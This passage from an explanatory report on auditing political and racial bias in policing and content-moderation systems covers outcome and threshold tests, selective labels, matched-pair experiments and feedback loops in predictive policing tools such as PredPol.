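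Convictions were 8.7% lower in the aligned years. States averaged 16 convictions a year, so this is a difference of one to two convictions per state each year. The effect rose to 12% when Davis and White left out the first three years after a party won the White House. New presidents took almost a year and a half on average to install their own US attorneys, so one would expect this increase if the appointees were responsible.

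Aligned states might have had fewer or less productive prosecutors, which should have reduced all federal criminal convictions. Davis and White therefore ran a placebo test on total convictions and found a fall of 2.3% that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about 6%, so staffing could still explain part of the result. However, controlling for total convictions left the estimate for corruption almost unchanged.

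The study has no data on defendants' parties. Prosecutors may have spared their allies in aligned states, pursued their opponents in other states, or both. The effect was clear under Republican presidents but not under Democratic ones, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant in the full sample.

An auditor of AI deployment can also use a political condition that switches on and off, as party control did in the study, where the average state's governorship changed party almost four times. If use of a system rises when a district moves into opposition and falls when it moves back, a steady trend can't explain both changes. The auditor could also adapt the study's placebo test by checking whether the same police force's searches for missing people, or its use of speed cameras, changed along with its scanning of crowds. If all of them rose together, the district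 may just have received more officers.

The method needs a lot of data. Davis and White's sample contains about 31,600 convictions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% difference at the 5% significance level, an auditor would need nearly 4,000 deployments, split about equally between aligned and opposition periods, even if each deployment were an independent decision. London's police carried out 180 in 2024. Results from a single place can also be misleading. In Colorado, convictions per million people were four times as high in non-aligned years as in aligned ones, a far larger gap than the average across the 50 states.

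### Deployments moved earlier

Davis and White found no sign that alignment mattered more in election years. They suggest this is compatible with Nyhan and Rehavi's findings, because elections may change when prosecutors charge each side without changing the total over a full electoral cycle. Nyhan and Rehavi likewise concluded that prosecutors had filed cases earlier rather than adding new ones.

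Moving deployments from after an election to before it changes the counts for both periods. Suppose police plan 20 deployments in side A's districts in the month before an election and 20 in the month after, then bring six of the later ones forward. The log will show 26 before and 14 after. The gap is 12, although only six deployments moved and the total is still 40. An auditor who looked only at the month before the election would wrongly conclude that police had added six deployments.

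Changing when deployments happen still matters, since scanning a neighbourhood shortly before a vote could discourage campaigning there. But the remedy would be a rule about timing, not a limit on the number of deployments. For prosecutions, Nyhan and Rehavi suggest enforcing the informal norm against bringing politically sensitive charges close to elections.

Early action also distorts difference-in-differences. If police in the opening example had already raised use in opposition districts from 10 to 13 because they expected the new government to win, the auditor would record a change of 5 there instead of 8, and the estimate would fall from 6 to 3. The auditor could avoid this by starting the comparison before the result was foreseeable. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) shows how to check how much a conclusion depends on assuming both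 that nobody acted early and that the trends were parallel.

### Budgets, rollouts and upgrades

Public bodies often spend what is left of their budgets at the end of the financial year. In Britain the year usually ends in March and local elections are usually in May, so a rush to use up overtime money could look like a pre-election surge. Subtracting the change in aligned districts removes this surge if both groups have the same budget cycle. Checking the same months in years without an election also helps, but would not reveal a budget that follows the electoral term.

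A staged rollout can look like political targeting because some districts receive the system before others. If opposition districts receive it six months before the rest because they have newer street lighting to mount it on, they will appear to be targets until the others catch up. The auditor should ask for the rollout schedule and find out who set it, and when. A schedule that predates the political event can't be a response to it, though the order could still reflect an earlier political choice.

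The other problem arises when the political change reaches districts at different times. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* warns that the standard regression may then be biased if the effect grows or shrinks over time. The regression partly uses districts that changed early as a comparison group for those that changed later. Suppose each district that elects an opposition council gets 2 extra uses per 100 zones in the first year and 6 in the second. When the second group of districts changes, its use rises by 2, while use in the first group rises by 4, from 2 extra uses to 6. Subtracting 4 from 2 gives −2, so the police appear to use the system less in opposition districts when they actually use it more. Comparing each group only with districts that have not yet changed, or never do, avoids this error.

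Software upgrades mainly affect counts of alerts. If the developer releases a version that matches more faces a week after a large protest, alerts will rise even if police keep the cameras in the same places. Counting deployments avoids this problem, unless police start using the system more because it works better. An upgrade can also affect the two sides differently. A version that is better at recognizing people in masks would produce more extra alerts at marches where masks are common, and an auditor using difference-in-differences would mistake that increase for an effect of politics. An auditor who has the version number for each deployment can check whether the rise began with the protest or with the upgrade. If both happened in the same week, the auditor can't separate their effects using alert counts and would have to run both versions on the same footage.

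## Testing for selection by person

Some deployers select individuals rather than places or dates. For example, a police force chooses whose social media to monitor, and a platform chooses whose posts to put through its strictest filter. The auditor can then often also check whether using the system on that person proved justified, for instance whether the monitoring found evidence of a crime.

The outcome test compares how often action against each group proves justified. If police monitor side A's supporters on a hunch but side B's only on strong evidence, their monitoring of side A should prove justified less often. A lower success rate for one group therefore suggests that the deployer acts against that group on weaker evidence. The economist Gary Becker proposed the test for bank loans, and researchers now often use it on police searches. It appeals to auditors because it needs data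 only on the people the deployer acted on, not on the whole eligible set.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) applies the outcome test to race rather than party, using data on 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Officers found drugs, weapons or other contraband in 32% of their searches of white drivers, 29% of searches of Black drivers and 19% of searches of Hispanic drivers. This suggests that they searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence.

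### Shorter sentences for opponents

Gordon (2009), in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions*, developed a political version of the test for US prosecutors. In the model, an official chooses a level of corruption, c, and investigators refer some officials to a prosecutor. Bringing a case costs the prosecutor k. It yields a benefit of c, plus a bonus b that depends on the official's party. The prosecutor therefore brings a case when

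c > k − b

A biased prosecutor has a larger b for opponents, which lowers the threshold for charging them, and so files weaker cases against them. Since more serious corruption brings longer sentences, charged opponents should receive shorter sentences on average than charged allies.

Sentences would also differ if one party's corruption were typically more serious. Gordon dealt with this by comparing cases under two consecutive presidents from different parties, Bill Clinton (1998–2000) and George W. Bush (2004–2006). A constant difference between the parties cancels out, as in any difference-in-differences. 謝 (2010), in slides that share the paper's title and reproduce its tables, gives these averages:

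| Average prison sentence | Under Bush (Republican) | Under Clinton (Democrat) |
|---|---|---|
| Republican defendants | 28.4 months (23 people) | 12.4 months (28 people) |
| Democratic defendants | 20.1 months (84 people) | 18.9 months (49 people) |
| Republicans minus Democrats | +8.3 months | −6.5 months |

The president's opponents received shorter sentences under both administrations, as the model predicts. The two gaps add up to almost 15 months, but the p-value is 6% even with a one-sided test. With statistical controls, the estimate ranged from about 16 to 33 months, depending on the method. The pattern was much stronger among public employees (30 months, with a p-value of 1%), though that result depends on only eight Republicans charged under Bush. There was almost no difference among private citizens.

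Dividing the total between the two administrations also requires further assumptions. Gordon reports other evidence that the results may understate the bias under Bush and overstate it under Clinton. Prosecutors charged more Democrats than Republicans under both presidents, but that is not evidence of bias by itself, because nobody knows how many officials of each party they could have charged.

Nyhan and Rehavi, whose data on the timing of charges include 99% of Gordon's partisan defendants, found a similar gap in sentences but explain it differently. In their data, prosecutors charged allies and opponents with crimes of similar severity. They then offered allies worse plea deals, perhaps for fear of appearing to favour them, and fewer allies accepted. To test this, Nyhan and Rehavi used *U.S. v. Booker*, a 2005 Supreme Court decision that freed judges from mandatory sentencing guidelines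 and so reduced prosecutors' influence. If the allies' crimes had been worse, judges should have continued to give them longer sentences, but the gap disappeared after the decision.

This is a serious objection to Gordon's interpretation, but it does not prove that prosecutors applied the same bar to both parties. Opponents faced 51% more counts than allies but pleaded guilty to only 22% more, which might mean that prosecutors padded the charges against them. Much of Gordon's Bush sample also dates from after *Booker*, when Nyhan and Rehavi would expect no gap, but the 8.3-month gap in that sample could easily be due to chance.

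The dispute shows why the measure of success should not depend on the deployer. If the moderators who choose which accounts to monitor also decide which posts broke the rules, they can raise or lower the success rate for either side. An auditor could have other reviewers judge a sample of the posts without seeing who wrote them.

### One bar, two success rates

Even with a perfect measure of success, the outcome test can make a neutral deployer look biased. Suppose police use an AI tool to monitor every account they estimate has more than a 20% chance of yielding evidence of a crime. Their estimates are correct, and groups A and B have 1,000 accounts each.

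| Chance of finding evidence | Accounts in group A | Accounts in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 150 |
| 25% | 100 | 0 |
| 15% | 100 | 100 |
| 2% | 800 | 750 |

Police monitor 100 accounts in group A and find evidence in 25 of them (25%). They monitor 150 in group B and find evidence in 90 (60%). The outcome test therefore suggests a lower bar for monitoring group A, although the bar is 20% for both groups.

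Now suppose police lower the bar to 10% for group B only. They monitor another 100 of its accounts and find evidence in 15, which brings group B's success rate down to 42% (105 out of 250). That is far above group A's 25%, so the test still suggests bias against group A when the police are actually biased against group B.

The test fails because the bar affects only borderline cases, while the success rate is an average over everyone above the bar. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu and colleagues think it explains the results in Raleigh, North Carolina, where police searched Black drivers twice as often as white drivers (4% against 2%) but also found contraband more often (16% against 13%). The outcome test would suggest that the police were biased against white drivers. But searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common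 in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers, and across the state such searches succeeded 52% of the time. These searches could have raised the success rate for Black drivers even if officers also searched them on weaker suspicion.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose relying on the outcome test only when the rates of action also suggest bias against the same group. In policing, the combined test finds bias against a group only if officers search its members more often and those searches succeed less often. In the example, police monitor group B more often, but that monitoring also succeeds more often, so the combined test is inconclusive, which is the correct result when the same bar applies to both groups.

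Gaebler and Goel applied their test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 discriminated against Hispanic people. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which they consider implausible given earlier research.

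They prove that the combined test can't find bias by a neutral decision-maker under one main condition. As risk rises, a group's share of the people at each level of risk must only rise or only fall. This condition approximately held in data on loans, law school admissions, bail and police stops. The example violates it, because group A has about half of the accounts at 2% and 15%, all of those at 25% and none at 60%. If group B had only 50 accounts at 60%, police would monitor group A twice as often as group B and still succeed less often with group A, so the combined test would wrongly find bias against group A.

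The condition is most likely to fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other. In a political audit, this could happen if police had informants in one movement but not in its rival. The police would then have near-certain cases in the first movement and only vague suspicions about the second.

### Estimating the bar itself

The threshold test, which Simoiu and colleagues developed, tries to work out where the bar is. It assumes that an officer correctly estimates the probability p that a driver has contraband, searches if p is at least t, and then finds contraband with probability p. For each group in each police department:

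search rate = P(p ≥ t)

success rate = average of p among drivers with p ≥ t

These two observed rates depend on three unknowns: the group's average risk, how much risk varies within the group, and the bar t. In one illustration, police search 71% of one group and succeed in 39% of those searches, and they search 64% of another group and succeed in 44%. Bars of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second can produce these figures, but so can bars of 30% and 25% if risk varies more within the second group. The data are therefore compatible with bias against either group.

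To choose between such explanations, the test makes two further assumptions. The first is that risk within each group follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The second is that differences between groups in the average and variation of risk follow the same pattern in every department, although the bars can differ freely. With four racial groups and 100 departments, the second assumption reduces the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates.

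The estimated bar was 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. The outcome test had also suggested bias against Asian drivers, because only 26% of searches of them succeeded, but the threshold test found little sign of it. In Raleigh, the threshold test estimated a bar of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, the opposite of what the outcome test suggested. As a placebo test, Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season, and found only small differences.

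Officers might have had legitimate reasons for using different thresholds. The data don't record which offence an officer suspected, and a lower threshold may be reasonable for more dangerous contraband. Simoiu and colleagues also note that searches may take less time in heavily policed neighbourhoods, so a decision about where to send officers could look like a decision about whom to search. Gaebler and Goel, one of whom helped to develop the threshold test, now criticize it because the data alone do not determine its estimates, which also depend on the exact form of the model.

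A comparison of two parties also provides too few observed rates to estimate the model. With D deployers and G groups, the model has 2(D + G − 1) + DG unknowns and 2DG observed rates. For two groups, that is 4D + 2 unknowns and 4D rates, so the model is two rates short however many deployers the auditor studies. The auditor would have to add a third group, such as people with no known party, or rely on prior assumptions about plausible values. With three groups, there are enough rates if the auditor has at least five deployers. An auditor of a single platform might treat its regional moderation teams as separate deployers, but only if each team sets its own threshold.

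### People the system was never used on

The deeper problem, which researchers call selective labels, is that outcomes exist only for people the deployer acted on. In the earlier example, an auditor knows that 25 of the 100 monitored accounts in group A contained evidence of a crime. Any number of the other 900 could have as well, so from the records alone, the share for the whole group could be anything from 2.5% to 92.5%. The table implies about 6%, but a real auditor wouldn't have it.

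The auditor therefore can't tell whether police ignored accounts in group B that were as suspicious as those they monitored in group A. One solution is to run the system on a random sample of the people the deployer passed over. That might be acceptable for public posts, but not for private messages. Victims' crime reports are another source of information, though they cover only some offences.

Selective records can also misrepresent the people in them. Knox and colleagues warned of this in police stop records, where stops of minority civilians include minor incidents for which officers would not have stopped a white person.

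The same could happen with party in place of race. Suppose officers with a facial recognition app watch 1,000 people on each side, and 100 on each side do something serious. The officers scan all 100 on each side and detain 20% of them. On side A, they also scan 300 people for trivial reasons and detain 5% of those.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| People officers watch | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People scanned | 400 | 100 |
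| People detained | 35 | 20 |
| Detentions per scan | 8.75% | 20% |
| Detentions per person watched | 3.5% | 2% |

An auditor who has only the scan log would conclude that officers treat side B more harshly, even though people on side A are 1.75 times as likely to be detained.

Knox and colleagues' correction for New York assumes that about a third of the recorded stops of Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory. They estimate that 39% of recorded uses of force against these groups were discriminatory, compared with 10% in an analysis that ignores bias in stops. Assuming a much lower share of discriminatory stops would give a smaller correction. Their *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error had set the share for Black civilians at 0.35 instead of 0.32 in one table, and that fixing it changed the results only slightly.

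*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) agrees that ignoring the selection can severely understate the risk of force for minorities, but proposes estimating a risk ratio for everyone police encounter, which requires fewer assumptions. In the example, side A's detention rate per scan is 0.4375 times side B's (8.75 ÷ 20), and its scan rate is 4 times side B's. Multiplying these gives a risk ratio of 1.75. An auditor who can estimate the ratio of the two scan rates can do this calculation without knowing how many people officers watched. The risk ratio measures discrimination only if the people on each side behaved similarly or the auditor adjusts for the differences.

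In their reply, Gaebler and colleagues measure bias only at the later stage. This works best when different people make the two decisions, and they accept that it is difficult for police use of force, where one officer often makes both. An auditor of facial recognition can use their approach if control room staff decide which matches to act on, because the auditor can review the same files as the staff. If the officer who chooses whom to scan also decides whom to detain, the auditor needs an estimate of how many people on each side the officer could have scanned.

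### Matched pairs on the live system

An experiment avoids the problem of missing cases because the auditor creates the cases. The auditor prepares pairs of accounts, documents or profiles that differ only in political content, and submits them to the live system. For example, two posts could use the same words to urge people to block a road, one for side A's cause and the other for side B's. Researchers have used this approach on social media platforms, and an auditor could also use it on other systems that accept submissions from the public.

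Testing the live system is important because a copy of the model leaves out the deployer's choices, such as regional thresholds, lists of accounts for stricter checks, and the order in which moderators read reports. Submitting the same pairs to both can help locate a bias. If the copy flags 5% of each side's posts but the live system removes 9% of side A's and 5% of side B's, the model is not the source of the gap. Logs provide a less clean comparison because real users differ in many ways and a removal log omits posts the system never checked.

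Randomization ensures that nothing except politics differs systematically between the two sides:

1. Write many pairs in different words, and have readers from both sides confirm that the two versions are equally heated.
2. Toss a coin to decide which account in each pair posts side A's version, so that neither side gets the older or more trusted accounts.
3. Randomize the order and time of posting, with a long enough gap that a spam filter does not catch the second post as a copy.
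4. Include some pairs in which both posts support the same side, as a placebo test of how often the system treats similar posts differently.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which version each account posted record the results.

The evidence comes from the pairs in which the system treated the two posts differently. Suppose that in 500 pairs it removed only side A's post 30 times and only side B's 12 times. If the system ignored politics, the removed post in each of these 42 pairs would be equally likely to come from either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time.

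Experiments need many pairs if the system rarely acts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

pairs, where a and b are the rates of action against each side. If the system removes 40% of side A's posts and 20% of side B's, about 80 pairs are enough. If it removes 4% and 2%, the auditor needs about 1,100. The formula ignores any similarity in how the system treats the two halves of a pair, which would reduce the number. It also assumes that each post gets a separate decision. If the platform restricts whole accounts, a thousand posts from 20 accounts provide little more evidence than 20 decisions.

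Ethics limits what the auditor can submit. Inflammatory posts could reach real people, and fake political accounts could influence the debate the auditor means to study, especially near an election. The auditor can reduce the harm by using mild content, keeping audiences small and deleting the posts afterwards. Sending police false reports about a march would be much worse, since it could bring officers to a peaceful crowd and may be a crime.

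Platforms' terms of service often prohibit fake accounts. A platform that discovers them may suspend them all, which ends the experiment, or suspend more on one side by chance, which distorts the results. The auditor can ask for permission, but a deployer that knows about the test may behave better while it lasts. A regulator with the power to test without notice would avoid this problem. New accounts also can't show how a deployer treats well-known activists, whose names may be on a watchlist because of years of political activity.

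Hiding information in real cases avoids some of these difficulties. Gaebler and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on race and criminal charges. In one, researchers varied the suspect's race in hypothetical cases and asked prosecutors what they would do. In the other, a field trial, they masked race in the police narratives that prosecutors used to decide charges in real cases. Similarly, when proposals to use facial recognition at marches go to a senior officer, a police force could hide the march's cause in a random half of them.

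Suppose the officer approves 60% of proposals for side A's marches and 40% for side B's when the cause is visible, but 50% and 48% when it is hidden. The gap falls from 20 points to 2, so knowing the cause accounts for about 18 points. The experiment wouldn't detect bias among the officers who write the proposals, and the date and place of a march may reveal its cause even when it is hidden. The experiment would also need about 950 proposals to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, more than five times the number of facial recognition deployments in London in 2024.

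## What predictive policing shows

In most of the cases so far, a person decided where to deploy a system. Place-based predictive policing software makes or at least recommends that decision itself, because it outputs a list of places for officers to patrol. The main studies of these systems measure race and income, but none measures party affiliation.

The best-known product is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. It became Geolitica in 2021, according to The Markup (2021), a US news site that investigates technology. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in an area at time t:

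rate(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate and tᵢ is the time of each past incident there. Each incident temporarily raises the predicted rate, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The size of the increase depends on θ, and ω determines how quickly it fades. If ω is 0.1 per day, the increase halves about once a week. The software marks the areas with the highest rates as boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) square, and officers are supposed to patrol them.

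Two areas with the same crime record get the same score regardless of who lives there, so an auditor who tested the model on matched records would find it neutral. But police records depend partly on where officers have been. This can create a feedback loop, in which data collected where a system was used leads to its later use in the same places.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016) gave the first well-known demonstration of this problem in *To predict and serve?*. They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, and chose drug use because health surveys cover it. They combined a 2011 national survey with a simulated population of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform, but West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, whose residents were largely non-white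 and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately.

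This first result shows that the algorithm reproduced a skew in the records. To test whether it would also increase the skew, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the data. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation can't be used to estimate how strong this feedback loop would be in practice.

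One objection is that people don't always use drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. The second simulation also doesn't depend on where drug users live. Another objection is that PredPol's makers advise against using it for drug crime, because officers have so much discretion in policing it. Lum answers that drugs were useful for the study because an independent measure existed, and that any records covering some neighbourhoods better than others would cause the same problem.

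### One officer and two neighbourhoods

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with a simple model. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and an urn of coloured balls represents the police records.

1. The urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the neighbourhood of that colour, and puts the ball back.
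3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.
4. Crimes in the other neighbourhood add nothing, because nobody was there to record them.

If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the police can never learn this from the records. A's share of patrols settles at a random value whose average is its starting share. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 200 red balls and 100 black ones, A will get about two-thirds of the patrols indefinitely.

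If the crime rates differ, the difference in patrols grows larger than the difference in crime. Suppose A has 55% of the crime and starts with a proportionate 55% of the patrols. A gets more visits than B, and each visit also finds more crime, so A's share of the new records is 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60%. Those records push its share of patrols above 55%, and the next batch pushes it higher. Ensign and colleagues prove that this process eventually sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with more crime, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%.

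They also applied the model to Lum and Isaac's data. The two areas of Oakland with the most drug records started with 609 and 379 incidents, and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 new drug incidents a day. The first area therefore had 56.7% of the drug crime but 61.6% of the records. If police update the patrol shares every 100 days, the first round goes like this on average:

- The officer spends 61.6% of days in the first area and finds 0.616 × 3.69 × 100 ≈ 227 incidents.
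- The officer spends the other 38.4% in the second area and finds 0.384 × 2.82 × 100 ≈ 108.
- The totals are now 836 and 487, so the first area's share of patrols rises to 63.2%.

The correction weights each discovered incident by 1 divided by the chance that the officer was there to discover it. An incident in the first area then counts as 1 / 0.616 = 1.62 records, and an incident in the second counts as 1 / 0.384 = 2.61. The 227 and 108 incidents become 369 and 282, which are in the same proportion as the true crime rates.

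| | First area's share of patrols, no correction | First area's share, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| After 100 days | 63.2% | 59.7% |
| After 200 days | 64.4% | 58.8% |
| After 300 days | 65.4% | 58.3% |
| True share of crime | 56.7% | 56.7% |

Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the method discards 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those in B. If A and B have equal crime, 90 incidents in A and 10 in B become 9 and 9. This changes only the data that go into the software, so a police force could do it without access to the code. When the researchers tried it in simulations of PredPol, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

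The correction works badly for places that police rarely visit. A third area of Oakland had only seven records, compared with 609 in the first, but an estimated 2.36 drug incidents a day. In a model of just these two areas, the officer would go to the third area about one day in 88, and a single incident there would count as 88 records. Choosing the officer's area by coin toss on 10% of days would reduce that weight to about 17. The police also can't calculate the weights without a record of their patrols.

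The theorem gives the long-run outcome but not the time needed to reach it. If two neighbourhoods with crime rates of 10% and 11% start with 100 records each, one officer making one visit a day would need about 8,000 years to reach a two-to-one split. A force making 1,000 visits a day would need about eight years. The loop is faster if the system discards old data, because recent patrols then make up more of the record. With the Oakland figures and no correction, the first area would have about 70% of patrols after 1,000 days. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, which removed 1% of the balls each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory, the first area ended up with practically all the patrols.

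Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, and residents of both areas report crime at the same rate, the paper's formula implies that the first area's share of patrols would settle at about 60%, only three percentage points above its share of crime.

### The field trial in Los Angeles

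Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for racial bias in a real deployment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol. Each day's map came at random from either an algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

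Across 510 days, the racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either in the divisions as a whole (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). But police made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third.

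Because the trial was randomized, it is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested, but it doesn't show that either was fair. If the analysts already sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods and the algorithm did the same, the trial would find little difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest.

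The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so incidents recorded on one kind of day could influence the maps for the other, and any loop would have affected both. Victims also report most burglaries and car thefts themselves, and the urn model predicts the least feedback for crimes reported this way. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if police use the method for arrests or for offences that give officers more discretion.

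A disparity is easier to justify if the patrols prevent crime. At the average amount of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites other evaluations of prediction tools that found no evidence of a benefit.

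### Leaked predictions from 38 US agencies

The Markup analysed 5.9 million of the PredPol predictions its reporters found on an unsecured server. PredPol made these predictions for 38 US police agencies between February 2018 and January 2021. The reporters compared them with census data for block groups, which are areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

In at least 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, the 5% of block groups with the most predictions had a higher Black share of residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. The Latino share was higher in at least 21 jurisdictions, and the white share in only about eight. Low-income households were overrepresented in at least 27. The pattern was weaker across all block groups, where the median correlation with the number of predictions was 0.16 for the Black share of residents, −0.26 for the white share and 0.27 for low-income households.

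This comparison uses the resident population as its benchmark, with no adjustment for crime. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the areas with more predictions were those where residents reported more crime. The Markup could not check whether the predicted crimes occurred, so its data can't confirm or refute his explanation. In some places, the residents were also the wrong people to count. In Farmers Branch, Texas, for example, many predictions were for car parks and businesses in affluent white neighbourhoods.

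The predictions were only recommendations, and The Markup could not determine how often police followed them. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2% of them, according to records that may be incomplete. Almost every other agency refused to release this information. The Markup measured the locations the software recommended, but an auditor who wants the exposure rate needs to know where officers went.

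MacDonald said that PredPol told its clients not to include offences without a clear victim, such as drug crimes, but that each agency decided for itself. Some ignored the advice, and in Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences. Another client was using it to predict protests in Bahrain, the only explicitly political use in any of these studies. The Markup mentions this use only in passing and left it out of the analysis, so there are no figures on where those predictions fell or what the authorities did with them.

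### Which crimes go in

Changing which offences the data covers can reverse the direction of a disparity. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using the city's crime records. It compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of conventional hot spot mapping, which sends police where crime has been densest over the past month or year. It tested each method in eight scenarios that varied the number of officers, whether residents reported crimes, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

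When PredPol used only assaults, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time, but when it used all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. Mount Vernon and Canton, both white neighbourhoods, were among those that most often got a larger share of police than of crime when it used all crimes.

PredPol was not clearly worse than hot spot mapping, the older method. In five of the eight scenarios, PredPol had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and white neighbourhoods. But in all eight, its patrols became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods, usually faster than with hot spot mapping. The comparison could therefore favour PredPol in a short trial but hot spot mapping in a longer one.

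These results don't contradict those from Oakland. Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, and assumed that residents reported 40% of them in every neighbourhood. Lum and Isaac argued that the records were already skewed. The Baltimore simulation also assumes that patrols don't deter crime.

Differences in how often residents report crimes can skew predictions even when the data include no crimes discovered by police. Semsar and colleagues describe Akpinar and others' earlier simulation of Bogotá, in which the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes, whatever the actual crime rate. If one party's supporters distrust the police and seldom call them, a system that relies on residents' reports could send their districts too few patrols.

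### Use in 2025 and 2026

Many of PredPol's American clients had given it up by 2021. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions, 11 said they no longer used it.

Predictive policing is widespread in Britain, and the government wants to expand it. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 of the country's police forces had used systems to predict crime or profile people, and that 32 of those had used them on places. Later that year the government announced an interactive crime map of England and Wales meant to predict theft, antisocial behaviour, knife crime and violent crime. Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that the map had £4 million of public money, with prototypes due that April and a rollout by 2030. Antisocial behaviour needs the closest scrutiny of these categories, because residents and officers have a lot of discretion over what counts.

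Outsiders would struggle to audit these systems. Jorgensen and colleagues note that, as of 2025, British police forces had published only two records under the government's transparency standard for algorithms, which they do not have to follow. Each force also makes its own decisions about AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*, though the government plans a new National Police Service that would standardize the technology. For now, an auditor has to treat each force as a separate deployer that chooses its own offences and areas.

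Jorgensen and colleagues held a workshop with police, academics and community representatives. All three groups that rated hot spot prediction there called it a medium risk, to be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* (2026) announced public meetings on the subject in London, Manchester and Bristol that autumn.

### Telling a feedback loop from a choice

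Feedback can make a political disparity outlast the people who wanted it. Suppose side A's district and side B's have the same amount of crime and 100 recorded offences each. In an election year, the police patrol side A's district heavily and record 100 extra offences there. A new police chief who has no interest in politics then starts using a prediction system that doesn't correct for feedback. Side A's district has 200 of the 300 recorded offences, so it gets about two-thirds of the patrols from then on. An auditor who looked only at the new chief's patrols would see the same two-to-one disparity that deliberate targeting could produce.

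The speed of the change is one clue to whether feedback or a deliberate decision caused it. In the Oakland example, feedback raised the first area's share of patrols by less than two percentage points in 100 days. If side A's share jumps by 20 points in the month after an election, the auditor should look for a decision someone made that month.

A more direct test is to rerun the software on the same period with the discovered incidents weighted or removed. If the disparity shrinks, police patrols helped create it. If it doesn't, the cause may be reported crime, the list of offences or the areas covered. The auditor should repeat the test regularly, because a system can pass when it is new and fail later. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about tests of machine learning models in general, and proposes simulating how a system and its surroundings will change together.

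People choose which offences the software counts, and the choice can be political. A force that adds unlawful assembly or obstructing a road to its data will send more patrols to the places where people march. If only one side has been marching, the software will flag that side's routes even though it has no information about politics. The auditor should find out who changed the list of offences and when, and rerun the software with the old list to see how much difference the change made.

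The choice of areas matters in the same way. If a force uses the software in eight of side A's ten districts and two of side B's, the software's predictions could still pass a test. The auditor therefore has to compare the districts that use it with those that don't.

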